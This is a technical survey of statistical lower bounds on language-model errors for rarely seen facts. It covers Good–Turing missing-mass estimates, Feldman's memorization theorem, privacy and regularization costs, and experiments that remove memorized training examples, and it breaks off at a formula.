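# Statistical lower bounds on errors for facts seen rarely in training

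## Unseen facts, singletons and the simplest error floor

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use such models to look up facts, and some of the answers are wrong. Many of the errors have causes that engineers can work on, such as false statements in the training text or a model with too little capacity. Others have a statistical cause. If a fact follows no pattern and the training text never stated it, even the best learner can only guess, and most such guesses are wrong. Several theorems quantify this with error floors, which are error rates that no learner can go below under stated assumptions. Anyone with access to the training data can estimate the simplest of these floors by counting the facts that appear there exactly once.

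### Facts with and without a pattern

The theorems concern arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts or from rules. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because knowing a million other people's birthdays does not help you infer it. A systematic fact follows from a rule that a learner can pick up from examples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example 572 < 120,523. A learner that can compare numbers will get this right without having seen the pair before, so there is no purely statistical reason it must make errors on such facts. Many real facts are partly predictable (a first name is a clue to a person's decade of birth), but the simplest theorem covers only purely arbitrary facts.

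In that case the training data consist of n examples, each stating one fact drawn independently from a fixed distribution in which some facts are common and others rare. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw after training is a fact absent from the training data. It measures probability rather than the number of facts, so a thousand missing facts that almost never come up may add less to it than one that comes up daily.

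A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. If ten examples give one person's birthday five times, a second person's three times, and the birthdays of two others once each, the singleton rate is two in ten, even though two of the four facts are singletons.

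Singletons are common because much real data is long-tailed, meaning that rare items together carry a substantial share of the probability. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points to evidence from both images and text. In SUN, a collection of labeled photographs, a few kinds of object have many examples and most have few. The same is true within a single kind of the different ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden from view. For text, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, counted the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files, and found that more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. It is harder to establish whether facts have as long a tail as words, but Kalai and Vempala think it plausible. The facts that come to mind are mostly well known, but the notes of a public meeting may contain many unremarkable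 ones that appear on no other page.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass cannot be calculated directly from the training data because it depends on the frequencies of facts that the data lack. The Good–Turing estimate approximates it with the singleton rate. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) recounts how Alan Turing met this problem during the Second World War. The key to the German navy's Enigma cipher included a three-letter sequence, which the operator picked from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. Operators picked some entries more often than others because the book tended to fall open where its binding was creased, and they often used the entry at the top of the page. Turing wanted to estimate, from a sample of entries already used, the probability that the current, unknown entry was among them. I. J. Good,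 who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953 with Turing's permission.

Two sums show why this works. Let p be the probability of some particular fact. All n training examples miss it with probability (1−p)^n, and when they do, the fact contributes p to the missing mass. Adding over all facts gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1−p)^n.

The same fact is a singleton when one of the n examples states it and the other n−1 do not, which has probability np(1−p)^(n−1). Adding over all facts gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

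expected singleton rate = Σ p(1−p)^(n−1).

The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of 1−p, so subtracting the first sum from the second leaves Σ p²(1−p)^(n−1). This equals 1/n times the expected total probability of the singletons. A total probability cannot exceed 1, so the difference lies between 0 and 1/n. The singleton rate is therefore too high on average by at most 1/n, which is one part in a million with a million examples.

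Leaving out one training example at a time gives an intuition for the result. The other n−1 examples lack the omitted example's fact exactly when that fact is a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the share of training examples that would be new to a learner trained on all the others, which makes it a natural estimate of the share of future examples that will be new to a learner trained on the full dataset.

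The more obvious method, using observed frequencies as probabilities, fails badly here because it assigns all the probability to facts in the sample and none to the rest. McAllester and Schapire give the extreme case of a large sample in which every word occurs once. Observed frequencies would put the total probability of those words at 1, when it is almost certainly near zero. The Good–Turing estimate puts the missing mass at 1, which is about right.

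So far the agreement is between averages over many imaginary training sets, whereas a real model has only one. McAllester and Schapire proved that the two quantities are also close in a single sample, whatever the distribution. With probability at least 1−δ they differ by no more than

2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) · (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ)),

which shrinks at the rate (ln n)/√n. The proof has two steps. Any fact with a probability well above (ln n)/n almost certainly appears in the sample, so only rare facts can be missing. Replacing one training example then moves both the singleton rate and the missing mass by very little, and a general inequality due to McDiarmid keeps a quantity near its average if no single example can move it far.

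The guarantee is rather loose at moderate sample sizes. At 95% confidence, the formula allows a gap of about 10.5 percentage points for a million examples and about half a point for a billion. McAllester and Schapire gave a much tighter bound on how far the missing mass can exceed the singleton rate, at most about 0.9 points for a million examples. An error floor instead needs a bound on how far the missing mass can fall below the singleton rate, and they left open whether an equally tight one held.

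McAllester and Ortiz (2003) returned to the problem in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*. The difficulty is that the absences of different facts are not independent. Draws that miss one fact must land on others, so one absence makes another less likely. Because the dependence always runs in this direction, McAllester and Ortiz could reduce the problem to one about sums of independent terms. Kalai and Vempala, who rely on both papers, put the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass at order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, in either direction and for any distribution.

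Typical errors are smaller than these guarantees. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate under the worst-case distribution is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. The root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.78/√n, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point at a million examples.

All of these results limit the absolute gap between the estimate and the missing mass, but a small absolute gap may still be large relative to a tiny missing mass. For example, with 1,000 equally common facts and 10,000 draws, the expected number of facts still missing is about 0.05. The missing mass is therefore usually exactly zero, yet about a third of samples contain at least one singleton, which makes the estimate positive. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without some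 assumption about the distribution, no estimator gets the ratio of the estimate to the missing mass right in every case. Assuming a power-law tail is sufficient. The estimate is thus most dependable for long-tailed data, where the floor is also most likely to be large enough to matter.

### A floor for learners that must answer

To get from missing mass to errors, treat each fact as a question with one correct answer, such as a person's name and that person's birthday. Suppose that every question has k possible answers, that each of them is equally likely to be the correct one, and that the correct answer to one question carries no information about the correct answer to another. Suppose also that the learner has to answer every question, with no option of abstention ("I don't know"), and that test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Then

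expected error rate ≥ (1 − 1/k) × missing mass.

The proof conditions on which questions appear in the training data. The learner's answer to any other question depends only on the training data, the question's wording and perhaps some random numbers. These are all independent of the correct answer, which is still equally likely to be any of the k possibilities, so the learner is wrong with probability 1−1/k. Weighting each unseen question by its probability and summing gives a contribution to the expected error of (1−1/k) times the missing mass. The questions that did appear contribute zero at best.

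This bound cannot be improved under these assumptions, because a simple learner attains it. Hutter analyzes a program that stores every labeled example in a table, looks up the answer when a question recurs, and picks at random among the K labels when the question is new. Its expected error is exactly (1−1/K) times the expected missing mass.

The expected error is an average over both the possible assignments of birthdays to people and the draw of the training data. For any one assignment, some program happens to print every birthday correctly. By the theorem, however, no learner can beat the floor on average over all assignments, so every learner has at least one assignment on which its error, averaged over the draw of the training data, is at least the floor.

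The expected singleton rate exceeds the expected missing mass by at most 1/n, so the floor can also be stated in terms of singletons, which can be counted. The expected error rate is at least (1−1/k) times the difference between the expected singleton rate and 1/n. The look-up table answers every singleton correctly and errs only on facts that never appear in training. Singletons matter only because the number of them per training example is approximately the total probability of the unseen facts.

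The bound does not depend on the number of parameters in the model. The proof assumes only that the learner's answers draw on no information beyond the training data, which is as true of a network with a trillion parameters as of a small table. More passes over the same text do not help, and neither does a longer computation before each answer, because no amount of reasoning can recover a birthday that nobody supplied. Hutter allowed an infinite number of parameters in order to separate the effect of data from the effect of size. A model that is too small to hold the facts it did see will also make errors on those, in addition to the floor.

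Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 random draws from the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally likely to be drawn. The chance that a given person never appears is (1−1/1,000)^1,000, or 36.77%. The expected singleton rate is (1−1/1,000)^999, or 36.81%. On average, about 368 of the people never appear, 368 appear once and 264 appear more than once. With n draws from n equally frequent facts, both percentages approach 1/e, about 36.8%, as n grows.

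A learner that remembers everything it saw answers correctly for about 632 people. For the other 368 it must guess among 365 dates, and on average it gets about one right. The error floor is therefore 364/365 of the missing mass, or about 36.7%. If the question had only two equally likely answers, such as whether the person was born on an even or an odd date, guessing would succeed half the time and the floor would drop to 18.4%. For most questions of who, where and when, the number of possible answers, k, is large enough that the factor 1−1/k barely matters.

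We can check the formula above against Feldman's calculation for a long-tailed case. Feldman assumes 50,000 items, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a learner that gets 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common labels that can be learned only by memorization, Feldman puts the lowest achievable error at about 15%. The formula gives 0.9 × 17%, or 15.3%.

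That 17% is less than half of the 36.8% that equal frequencies would give for the same numbers of items and examples. A long tail doesn't necessarily raise the floor, because the common items at the head hold much of the probability and appear in nearly every sample. But with a long tail, the missing mass shrinks more slowly as the data grow. With ten times as many examples, it falls to 0.0045% for equal frequencies but only to about 2.4% for the 1/i frequencies.

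### How the floor falls with more data

More training examples lower the floor, and how quickly they do so depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the supply of facts is unlimited and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), with a greater than 1. (Power laws of this kind also go by the name of Zipf distributions.) After n draws, facts with a frequency well above 1/n have almost certainly appeared, and most facts with a frequency well below 1/n have not. The border lies where i^(−a) is about 1/n, which is at rank n^(1/a). The facts beyond a given rank r have a total probability proportional to r^(−(a−1)). Putting n^(1/a) in place of r gives a missing mass proportional to

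n^(−(1−1/a)).

Hutter derives the same law by approximating the sum Σ p(1−p)^n with an integral, which also gives the constant factor. With frequencies scaled as in his model, this constant is 0.886 for a = 2 and 1.177 for a = 1.1. His simulated learning curves closely match both the exponents and the constants, except at very small n.

The exponent 1−1/a is ½ when a = 2, so tenfold data divides the missing mass by about 3.2. When a = 1.1 it is only 1/11, and tenfold data cuts the missing mass by about 19%. To halve the floor takes four times the data in the first case and 2,048 times in the second. Hutter's constants give the following values:

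| Training examples | Missing mass, a = 2 | Missing mass, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.089% | 33.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.0028% | 17.9% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00009% | 9.5% |

In the right-hand column, a millionfold increase in data reduces the missing mass by less than a factor of four, so the floor is close to constant for anyone who has already collected most of the available text. In the left-hand column, the floor is negligible at any dataset size now used for language models. If models still make errors on facts of that kind, the errors must have another cause.

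The missing mass falls at different rates for other distributions. With a fixed, finite number m of equally common facts, it is (1−1/m)^n, which falls exponentially with n. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the missing mass falls roughly as 1/n. Hutter also shows that if infinitely many facts have positive probability, then however large n gets, there are still larger sample sizes at which the missing mass is at least of order 1/n. The error floor therefore cannot fall exponentially in that case.

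Real text fits the power law only in part. Hutter treated the word frequencies in the 20,469-word sample as the true distribution and computed the memorizing program's learning curve for any task of sorting words into classes. A power law fitted reasonably well at moderate n. At larger n the error fell faster than the law predicts, because the sample has a finite number of distinct words and even the rarest eventually appear. The frequencies were also close to the case a = 1, where the formula predicts no decline. Frequencies proportional to 1/i add up to infinity over an endless list, so such a law must break down at some rank, and how the floor changes as n grows further depends on that rank.

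Hutter was trying to explain why the measured error of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of data, often with an exponent below ½, which is a broader question than how often they get memorized facts wrong. He calls his own model totally unrealistic for that purpose because its learner never generalizes from one item to another, and he does not know whether the link between the two exponents holds outside the model. Later theory has moved toward learners that do generalize. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) counts Hutter's account among the approaches that rest on memorization, and combines Zipf-distributed features with a model of data that has a hierarchical structure for a network to discover. The lack of generalization is a fair criticism for systematic facts, but arbitrary facts have no structure to discover,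 so for them the memorizing program is the best learner available and its error curve is the floor. In Hutter's analysis, mislabeled training examples add error of their own but leave the power-law term unchanged.

Kalai and Vempala mention that in power-law data, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows. This is compatible with a falling error floor because the singleton rate divides the number of singletons by the number of examples, n, rather than by the number of distinct facts. With frequencies proportional to i^(−a), the proportion of distinct observed facts that are singletons settles at 1/a, which is half for a = 2 and 91% for a = 1.1. But the number of distinct observed facts grows only as n^(1/a), more slowly than n, so the singleton rate keeps falling at the same pace as the missing mass.

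## Feldman's theorem: the cost of not memorizing examples seen once

The look-up table reaches the error floor because it stores every example, including those it will never need again. Neural networks come close to doing the same. According to Feldman, deep-learning models typically fit 95–100% of their training labels even when they get only 50–80% of new examples right, so they must be fitting many odd or wrong labels. Feldman's theorem shows that on long-tailed data, every singleton whose label a learner fails to reproduce adds to its expected error, on top of the floor that comes from facts it never saw. This counts against the traditional advice to keep models from fitting such labels, which assumed that a model that fits every oddity has missed the pattern.

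### The model

Feldman's basic model has N items and a set of possible labels. An item could be a person and its label that person's birthday, although Feldman was mainly thinking of image classification. The learner receives n examples, each an item drawn from a distribution together with its label, and must then label items drawn from the same distribution.

The learner may have rough information about the overall spread of frequencies, such as a few common items and a great many rare ones, but not about which item has which frequency. To model this, Feldman assigns each item a random entry from a list of N frequencies, then rescales the assigned values so that they sum to 1. The labels are also drawn at random, independently of the frequencies. Depending on the distribution they are drawn from, the labels may be completely unpredictable or partly predictable from one another.

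A learner's error in this model is an average over the frequencies, the labels, the training sample and any randomness in the learner. Averaging over frequencies serves a similar purpose to averaging over labels in the simple floor, because for any one set of frequencies, some learner happens to ignore exactly the items that will hardly ever come up again.

### A measure of label memorization

Label memorization means predicting an example's label correctly only because that example was in the training data. Feldman gave it a formal definition. For a learner A, a training set S and the i-th example in it, with item xᵢ and label yᵢ,

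mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i],

where h is the trained model and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If a network labels a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and in 10% of runs that leave it out, the score is 0.85. If the second figure is 93%, the score is only 0.02, because the other examples were enough to infer the label. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score is above some fixed value such as 0.5.

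Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, describe this score as the influence of an example on its own prediction, and they distinguish it from overfitting. Several earlier works had equated memorization with the generalization gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Averaged over all training examples, the expected memorization score equals the expected gap, provided that one measures accuracy on new data with a model trained on one example fewer. But the gap is a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't identify the memorized examples. A large gap also doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The look-up table labels its training data perfectly, so its gap equals its error on new data, yet no learner does better on arbitrary facts.

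### The theorem and its proof

Let opt be the lowest expected error that any learner can achieve in the model, and say that a learner fits an example if the trained model gives the label it saw. Then

expected error ≥ opt + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted.

The factor τ₁ is the cost per singleton. It is

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of an item and E denotes the average over the frequencies that an item can have in the model.

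This fraction, τ₁, is the expected frequency of an item that appeared exactly once. An item with frequency α appears once in n draws with probability proportional to α(1−α)^(n−1). By Bayes' rule, seeing an item once therefore shifts belief towards values of α that make this expression large. Averaging the possible values of α, weighted by this expression, gives τ₁. If all N items are equally common, the sighting gives no new information about the item's frequency, and τ₁ is 1/N.

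For the proof, take any particular training set. The learner's expected error is a sum over all items, in which each item contributes the probability that the learner mislabels it times the item's expected frequency given the data. Multiplying the two is legitimate because frequencies and labels are independent, so an item that is hard to label is no more and no less likely to come up. For a singleton the expected frequency is τ₁. (Because Feldman assigns frequencies to items independently before rescaling them, this expectation depends only on how often that item appeared, whatever the counts of the others.)

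An item in the training data adds nothing to the sum if the learner reproduces its label, and each singleton the learner gets wrong adds τ₁. For items not in the training data, the best any learner can do is predict the most probable label, and opt is the error that remains. The full theorem also has terms of the same form for items that appeared twice, three times and so on. It holds for every individual training set as well as on average.

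The optimal learner stores every label it sees and predicts the most likely label for each unseen example. It can do this without the list of frequencies.

### Why a learner cannot pick out the useful singletons

Feldman distinguishes atypical items, whose frequency is around 1/n, from outliers, which are far rarer. An atypical item seen once in training is worth remembering because it has a fair chance of appearing in a test of similar size, whereas an outlier will probably never appear again.

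In one of Feldman's examples, half of the probability belongs to n/2 atypical items with frequency 1/n each, and the other half to n²/2 outliers with frequency 1/n² each, where n is the number of training examples. With n = 50,000, there are 25,000 atypical items and 1.25 billion outliers. On average, about 9,200 of the atypical items and 25,000 of the outliers appear exactly once in training. Those atypical items together make up 18.4% of future test questions, and those outliers only 0.001%.

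A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. But in the training data alone, all 34,200 singletons look the same, since each is one item with one label. If the learner discards half of them, it will on average discard half of the atypical ones too, which lowers its accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points when there are two equally likely labels. It therefore has to fit the outliers to be sure of fitting the useful atypical ones. A singleton here has a 27% chance of being atypical, which is why τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

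Some standard methods for deciding how closely to fit the data fail for the same reason. They rely on upper bounds on a learner's error that hold for any distribution, and such a bound must allow for the possibility that all singletons are outliers, in which case fitting them has no benefit. Feldman shows that a learner that chose how many labels to memorize by minimizing such a bound would memorize none of the singletons.

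The argument depends on the learner having no other clue to an item's frequency. A reader who sees a minister's date of appointment and a bus ticket's serial number can guess which is more likely to come up again. Where the wording of an example gives such clues, a learner could skip some singletons with less added error than τ₁ suggests.

### A long-tailed example in numbers

Feldman's main numerical example is the Zipf distribution from the previous section, with 50,000 items, 50,000 training examples and about 17% singletons. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest item, 0.09/n. In the worst case, the added error for each singleton not memorized would be only that 0.09/n.

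Multiplying the 0.17n singletons by 0.47/n gives their share of future test questions, 8%. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons gets a tenth of them right, so its excess error is 0.9 × 8%, or about 7 percentage points.

| Items | Share of training examples | Share of test questions | Error if the learner fits singletons | Error if it guesses on singletons |
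|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| Seen once | 17% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| Seen more than once | 83% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The 15% is the error floor, and the 7% is avoidable because the correct labels were in the training data and the learner didn't memorize them. A learner that guesses on singletons has a total error of between 22% and 23%, about a third of which is avoidable. With only two labels, the floor is 8.5% and the avoidable excess is 4 points.

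If the training set grows to 500,000 examples from the same 50,000 items and ten labels, the error floor falls to about 2.1%, but guessing on singletons still adds about 3.3 points. Most of the error of a learner that guesses this way would then be avoidable, because the items it saw once come up in the test more often than the items it never saw.

### Wrong labels

The theorem so far assumes that every label is correct. Feldman extends it to data with incorrect labels by multiplying the added error from each unfitted singleton by a confidence margin. The margin is the probability that the observed label is the true one, minus the probability of the most likely alternative, or zero if that difference is negative.

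Suppose we replace 20% of the labels with a random choice among the ten. An observed label is then correct with probability 82%, each alternative has probability 2%, and the margin is 0.8. In the Zipf example, a learner that guesses on singletons now loses about 5.8 points instead of 7.2. A learner that fits the singletons stores the wrong label for about 18% of them, but it still does better than the one that guesses because it cannot tell which labels are wrong.

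When a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, however, the learner can infer the right label from them. The margin is then zero, and the theorem implies no added error from ignoring the wrong label. Memorizing the wrong label can do harm in this case.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that theories of this kind treat noise as a subset of atypical data. They distinguish a photograph of a lobster on a cluttered background, which calls for a model with better features, from a photograph of a crab mislabeled as a lobster, which calls for a corrected label. This distinction is useful to anyone who can check the labels, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a learner with one label and no other evidence about it. A second annotator would supply such evidence and change the confidence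 margin.

### From single items to groups of similar examples

The basic model assumes that the same item can come up again, as a question about a particular birthday can, but the same photograph almost never does. One could therefore alter any image classifier to mislabel every training photograph without changing its error on new ones. Fitting the training data can matter only if it affects the classifier's answers to similar inputs.

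Feldman therefore replaces items with subpopulations, such as one species of bird seen from one angle. Each subpopulation has a single label and an unknown frequency, and a singleton is now the only training example from its subpopulation. The extended theorem requires a coupling condition. For a subpopulation with one training example, the distribution of the model's predictions on that example may differ from the distribution on new examples from the same subpopulation by at most 1−λ₁ in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of labels). The two distributions must match when λ₁ is 1, while a λ₁ of 0 allows the training example to have no effect on predictions for the rest of the subpopulation.

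In the extended theorem, each unfitted singleton adds λ₁τ₁ to the lower bound on error. This term follows directly from the coupling condition when the learner always gets the example wrong. If the learner gets it wrong only with probability w, the condition by itself guarantees an error of w−(1−λ₁) on fresh members, which is a little less than λ₁w.

Coupling is easiest to prove for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. If every subpopulation forms a tight cluster well away from the others, λ₁ is 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, if the data have many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly uncorrelated. For deep networks he argues only by analogy, on the grounds that their last layer behaves in some ways like both of these methods. How far the theorem applies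 to deep networks is therefore an empirical question.

The theorem accounts only for how memorizing an example helps on other examples from the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorization can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, τ₁ understates what a learner loses by not memorizing.

### When singletons cost little to ignore

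A high singleton rate always means a large missing mass, by the Good–Turing estimate, but singletons are worth fitting only if a substantial share of the probability belongs to items with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that, for large n, τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the total probability of the items with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. In the Zipf example, those items hold about 16% of the probability, so the bound is only 0.03/n, far below the actual 0.47/n. The bound is useful mainly for showing which part of the distribution matters.

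The opposite case arises when 100 common items, each with a frequency of 0.5%, replace the 25,000 atypical items in the earlier example with 1.25 billion outliers. Half of the 50,000 training examples are still singletons, and the missing mass is still about 50%, so the error floor with two labels is 25%. Yet a learner that guesses on every singleton adds only about 0.0005 percentage points to its error, because almost none of them will come up again. Feldman proves more generally that if no items have frequencies between some small value θ and a multiple of 1/n that grows only logarithmically, then τ₁ is at most 2θ.

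Labels that a learner can infer are another exception. It follows from the definition of the memorization score that

error on a training example = error when that example is left out − memorization score.

If the other examples already determine the label, the error on the left-out example is zero, and the learner can fit the example without memorizing it. Ignoring singletons then adds no error for a learner that has found the rule. For a systematic fact such as a sum, neither the 15% nor the 7% in the table would apply.

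Whether a label can be inferred may depend on the learner's computing power as well as on the data. A simple rule, such as a pseudorandom function from cryptography, can generate labels that look random to any program with a realistic running time. Feldman's argument also applies to these labels, because a learner that cannot find the rule must memorize each label separately.

### The cost of privacy and regularization

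Some training methods limit memorization on purpose. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. A small ε means strong privacy. The guarantee protects people whose records are in the training data, but it also prevents a model from relying on any single record.

Feldman derives the excess error from a weak version of the privacy guarantee that protects only the labels. If a singleton has ten equally likely labels, a model that ignores the observed one is right 10% of the time. A private model fits the singleton with probability at most e^ε times that, plus δ, or e^ε/10 + δ. For ε = 1 and a negligible δ this is 27%, and in the Zipf example the excess error is at least 5.9 points. Once ε exceeds about 2.3, the bound is above 100%, and the theorem no longer implies any excess error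 for ten labels.

Experiments had already found lower accuracy with private training. Feldman cites 2017 results by Papernot and colleagues, in which private models reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot later found outliers and atypical cases among the images that private models get wrong.

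*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DP-SGD, the most common private training method, which caps each example's influence on each training step and then adds random noise. In tests on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary models were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while private models did markedly worse on the atypical ones. The paper's mathematical result is weaker evidence, because it compares upper bounds on the two error rates, and a higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error. The experiments also used ε = 8, which makes e^ε almost 3,000. With ten classes, Feldman's bound is uninformative at that setting, so the losses must come from the particular way DP-SGD achieves privacy.

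The cost of limited memorization can fall unevenly on different groups of people. Feldman compares three groups with ten labels and Zipf frequencies, for a learner whose memorization score never exceeds 0.5. (Label privacy with ε = 1.8 has the same cost.)

| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added cost of limited memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
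| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| More varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The same restriction raises the small group's error by more than twice as much as the large group's. The small group's total error is 11.5 points higher, but 9.5 of those points come from the floor and would remain even with unlimited memorization. Only more data from that group would remove them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov observed such an uneven effect in 2019, when private training reduced accuracy more for minority classes than for majority ones. Feldman suggests that developers could even out the added error by applying weaker privacy or regularization to some groups, if the gain in accuracy justifies the greater risk to privacy.

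Regularization techniques discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that some of these techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels with little effect on their accuracy with real ones, and concluded that memorization is not necessary for learning. Feldman replies that nearly all of the regularized networks were still memorizing, since they fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on new images. In the two cases where training accuracy dropped noticeably, to about 97%, a weaker ability to fit random labels was accompanied by lower test accuracy.

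Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an extra, random label and trained a small additional layer to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. Since nobody can infer a random label, success indicates that the representation still identifies individual images. They then penalized the network for producing representations that let the layer predict these labels.

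On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the penalty lowered test accuracy, as Feldman's theory would suggest. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of ImageNet. On a long-tailed version of the dataset, the penalized network could no longer recognize the classes with few training images. They argue that memorization helps where examples are sparse and hurts where there are enough of them to reveal the real pattern. That is compatible with the theorem, in which failing to fit an example seen once adds to the error, but ignoring a bad label that many good ones contradict does not.

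The improvement on full ImageNet is also hard to attribute to less memorization. The penalty acted on the network's last layer, but random labels became easier to predict from several earlier layers, so some of the memorization had moved there. When the researchers suppressed memorization throughout the network by penalizing all twelve layers, test accuracy did not improve.

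## Experiments that remove memorized examples

Nobody can check Feldman's theorem directly against a collection of photographs, because nobody knows which photographs belong to the same subpopulation or how common each subpopulation is. But experiments can test its consequences. If a network must memorize rare examples to do well, removing them from its training data should lower its accuracy, mainly on test examples that resemble the removed ones. Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the first tests of this kind in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

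### Estimating memorization from random subsets

Feldman's memorization score compares models trained with and without a single example. Computing it directly for 50,000 examples, with a standard error below 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the models have seen any given example and 30% have not, so the same models serve for every example at once:

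estimated memorization = accuracy on the example among models that saw it − accuracy on it among models that did not.

Measuring both accuracies on a test image instead gives the training example's influence on that image. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST. With 2,000 models, their bound on the root-mean-square error of an estimate is about 0.05.

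The estimate uses random subsets 30% smaller than the full training set, so it can differ from the exact score for items that appear twice. Suppose two identical photographs have a label that nothing else in the data predicts. Removing one from the full dataset has no effect because the other remains, so the exact score is zero. In the random subsets, the second copy is also missing 30% of the time, so the estimated score is about 0.3.

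### Removing images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had an estimated memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, 18,099 scored above 0.25. Networks memorized far less of MNIST, where the handwritten digits vary little and each has thousands of examples.

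The gap between 3.4 and 2.6 points is modest. Removing a random 32% of the images also removes about a third of the memorized ones, so the comparison group loses some useful examples too. The memorized images with scores near 1 included atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled pictures.

Feldman and Zhang tested whether memorizing one image helps with others like it. They searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class. The training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and including it in the training set had to raise accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15.

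| Dataset | Pairs | Test images involved | Share of test set | Test images with just one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations with one representative. The training and test images in each pair usually look alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, however, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

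Feldman and Zhang then removed every CIFAR-100 training image that belonged to a pair and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of that loss, 2.38 of the 2.54 points, came from the 888 test images that the removed images were paired with, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Removing the same training images would probably reduce accuracy less on a new test set, because Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on this one.

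The pairs confirm a benefit for only a small minority of the memorized images. On ImageNet, about 410,000 training images (32%) are memorized, but there are only 1,641 pairs. This is partly because the test set has only one image for every 26 in training. But if every memorized image came from a subpopulation with frequency 1/n, we would still expect about 16,000 matches. Many memorized images must therefore come from rarer subpopulations, or have too little influence to pass the threshold of 0.15.

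The results do not depend much on the random subsets. Two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models agreed on about 82% of the pairs, and other network designs gave similar results. However, a method that needed less computation failed. When Feldman and Zhang trained the network once on all the data and retrained only its last layer on each subset, the number of CIFAR-100 images scoring above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. Most of the memorization had taken place in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every image.

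### Removing sentences

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks. They retrained only the last layers of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in Yahoo! Answers, it picks which of ten topics a question and its answer belong to. The training sets had 6,920 examples for SST-2 and 10,000 for each of the other tasks.

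Instead of training thousands of models, they calculated a score from one trained model:

memorization score = −∇P(y|x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, y).

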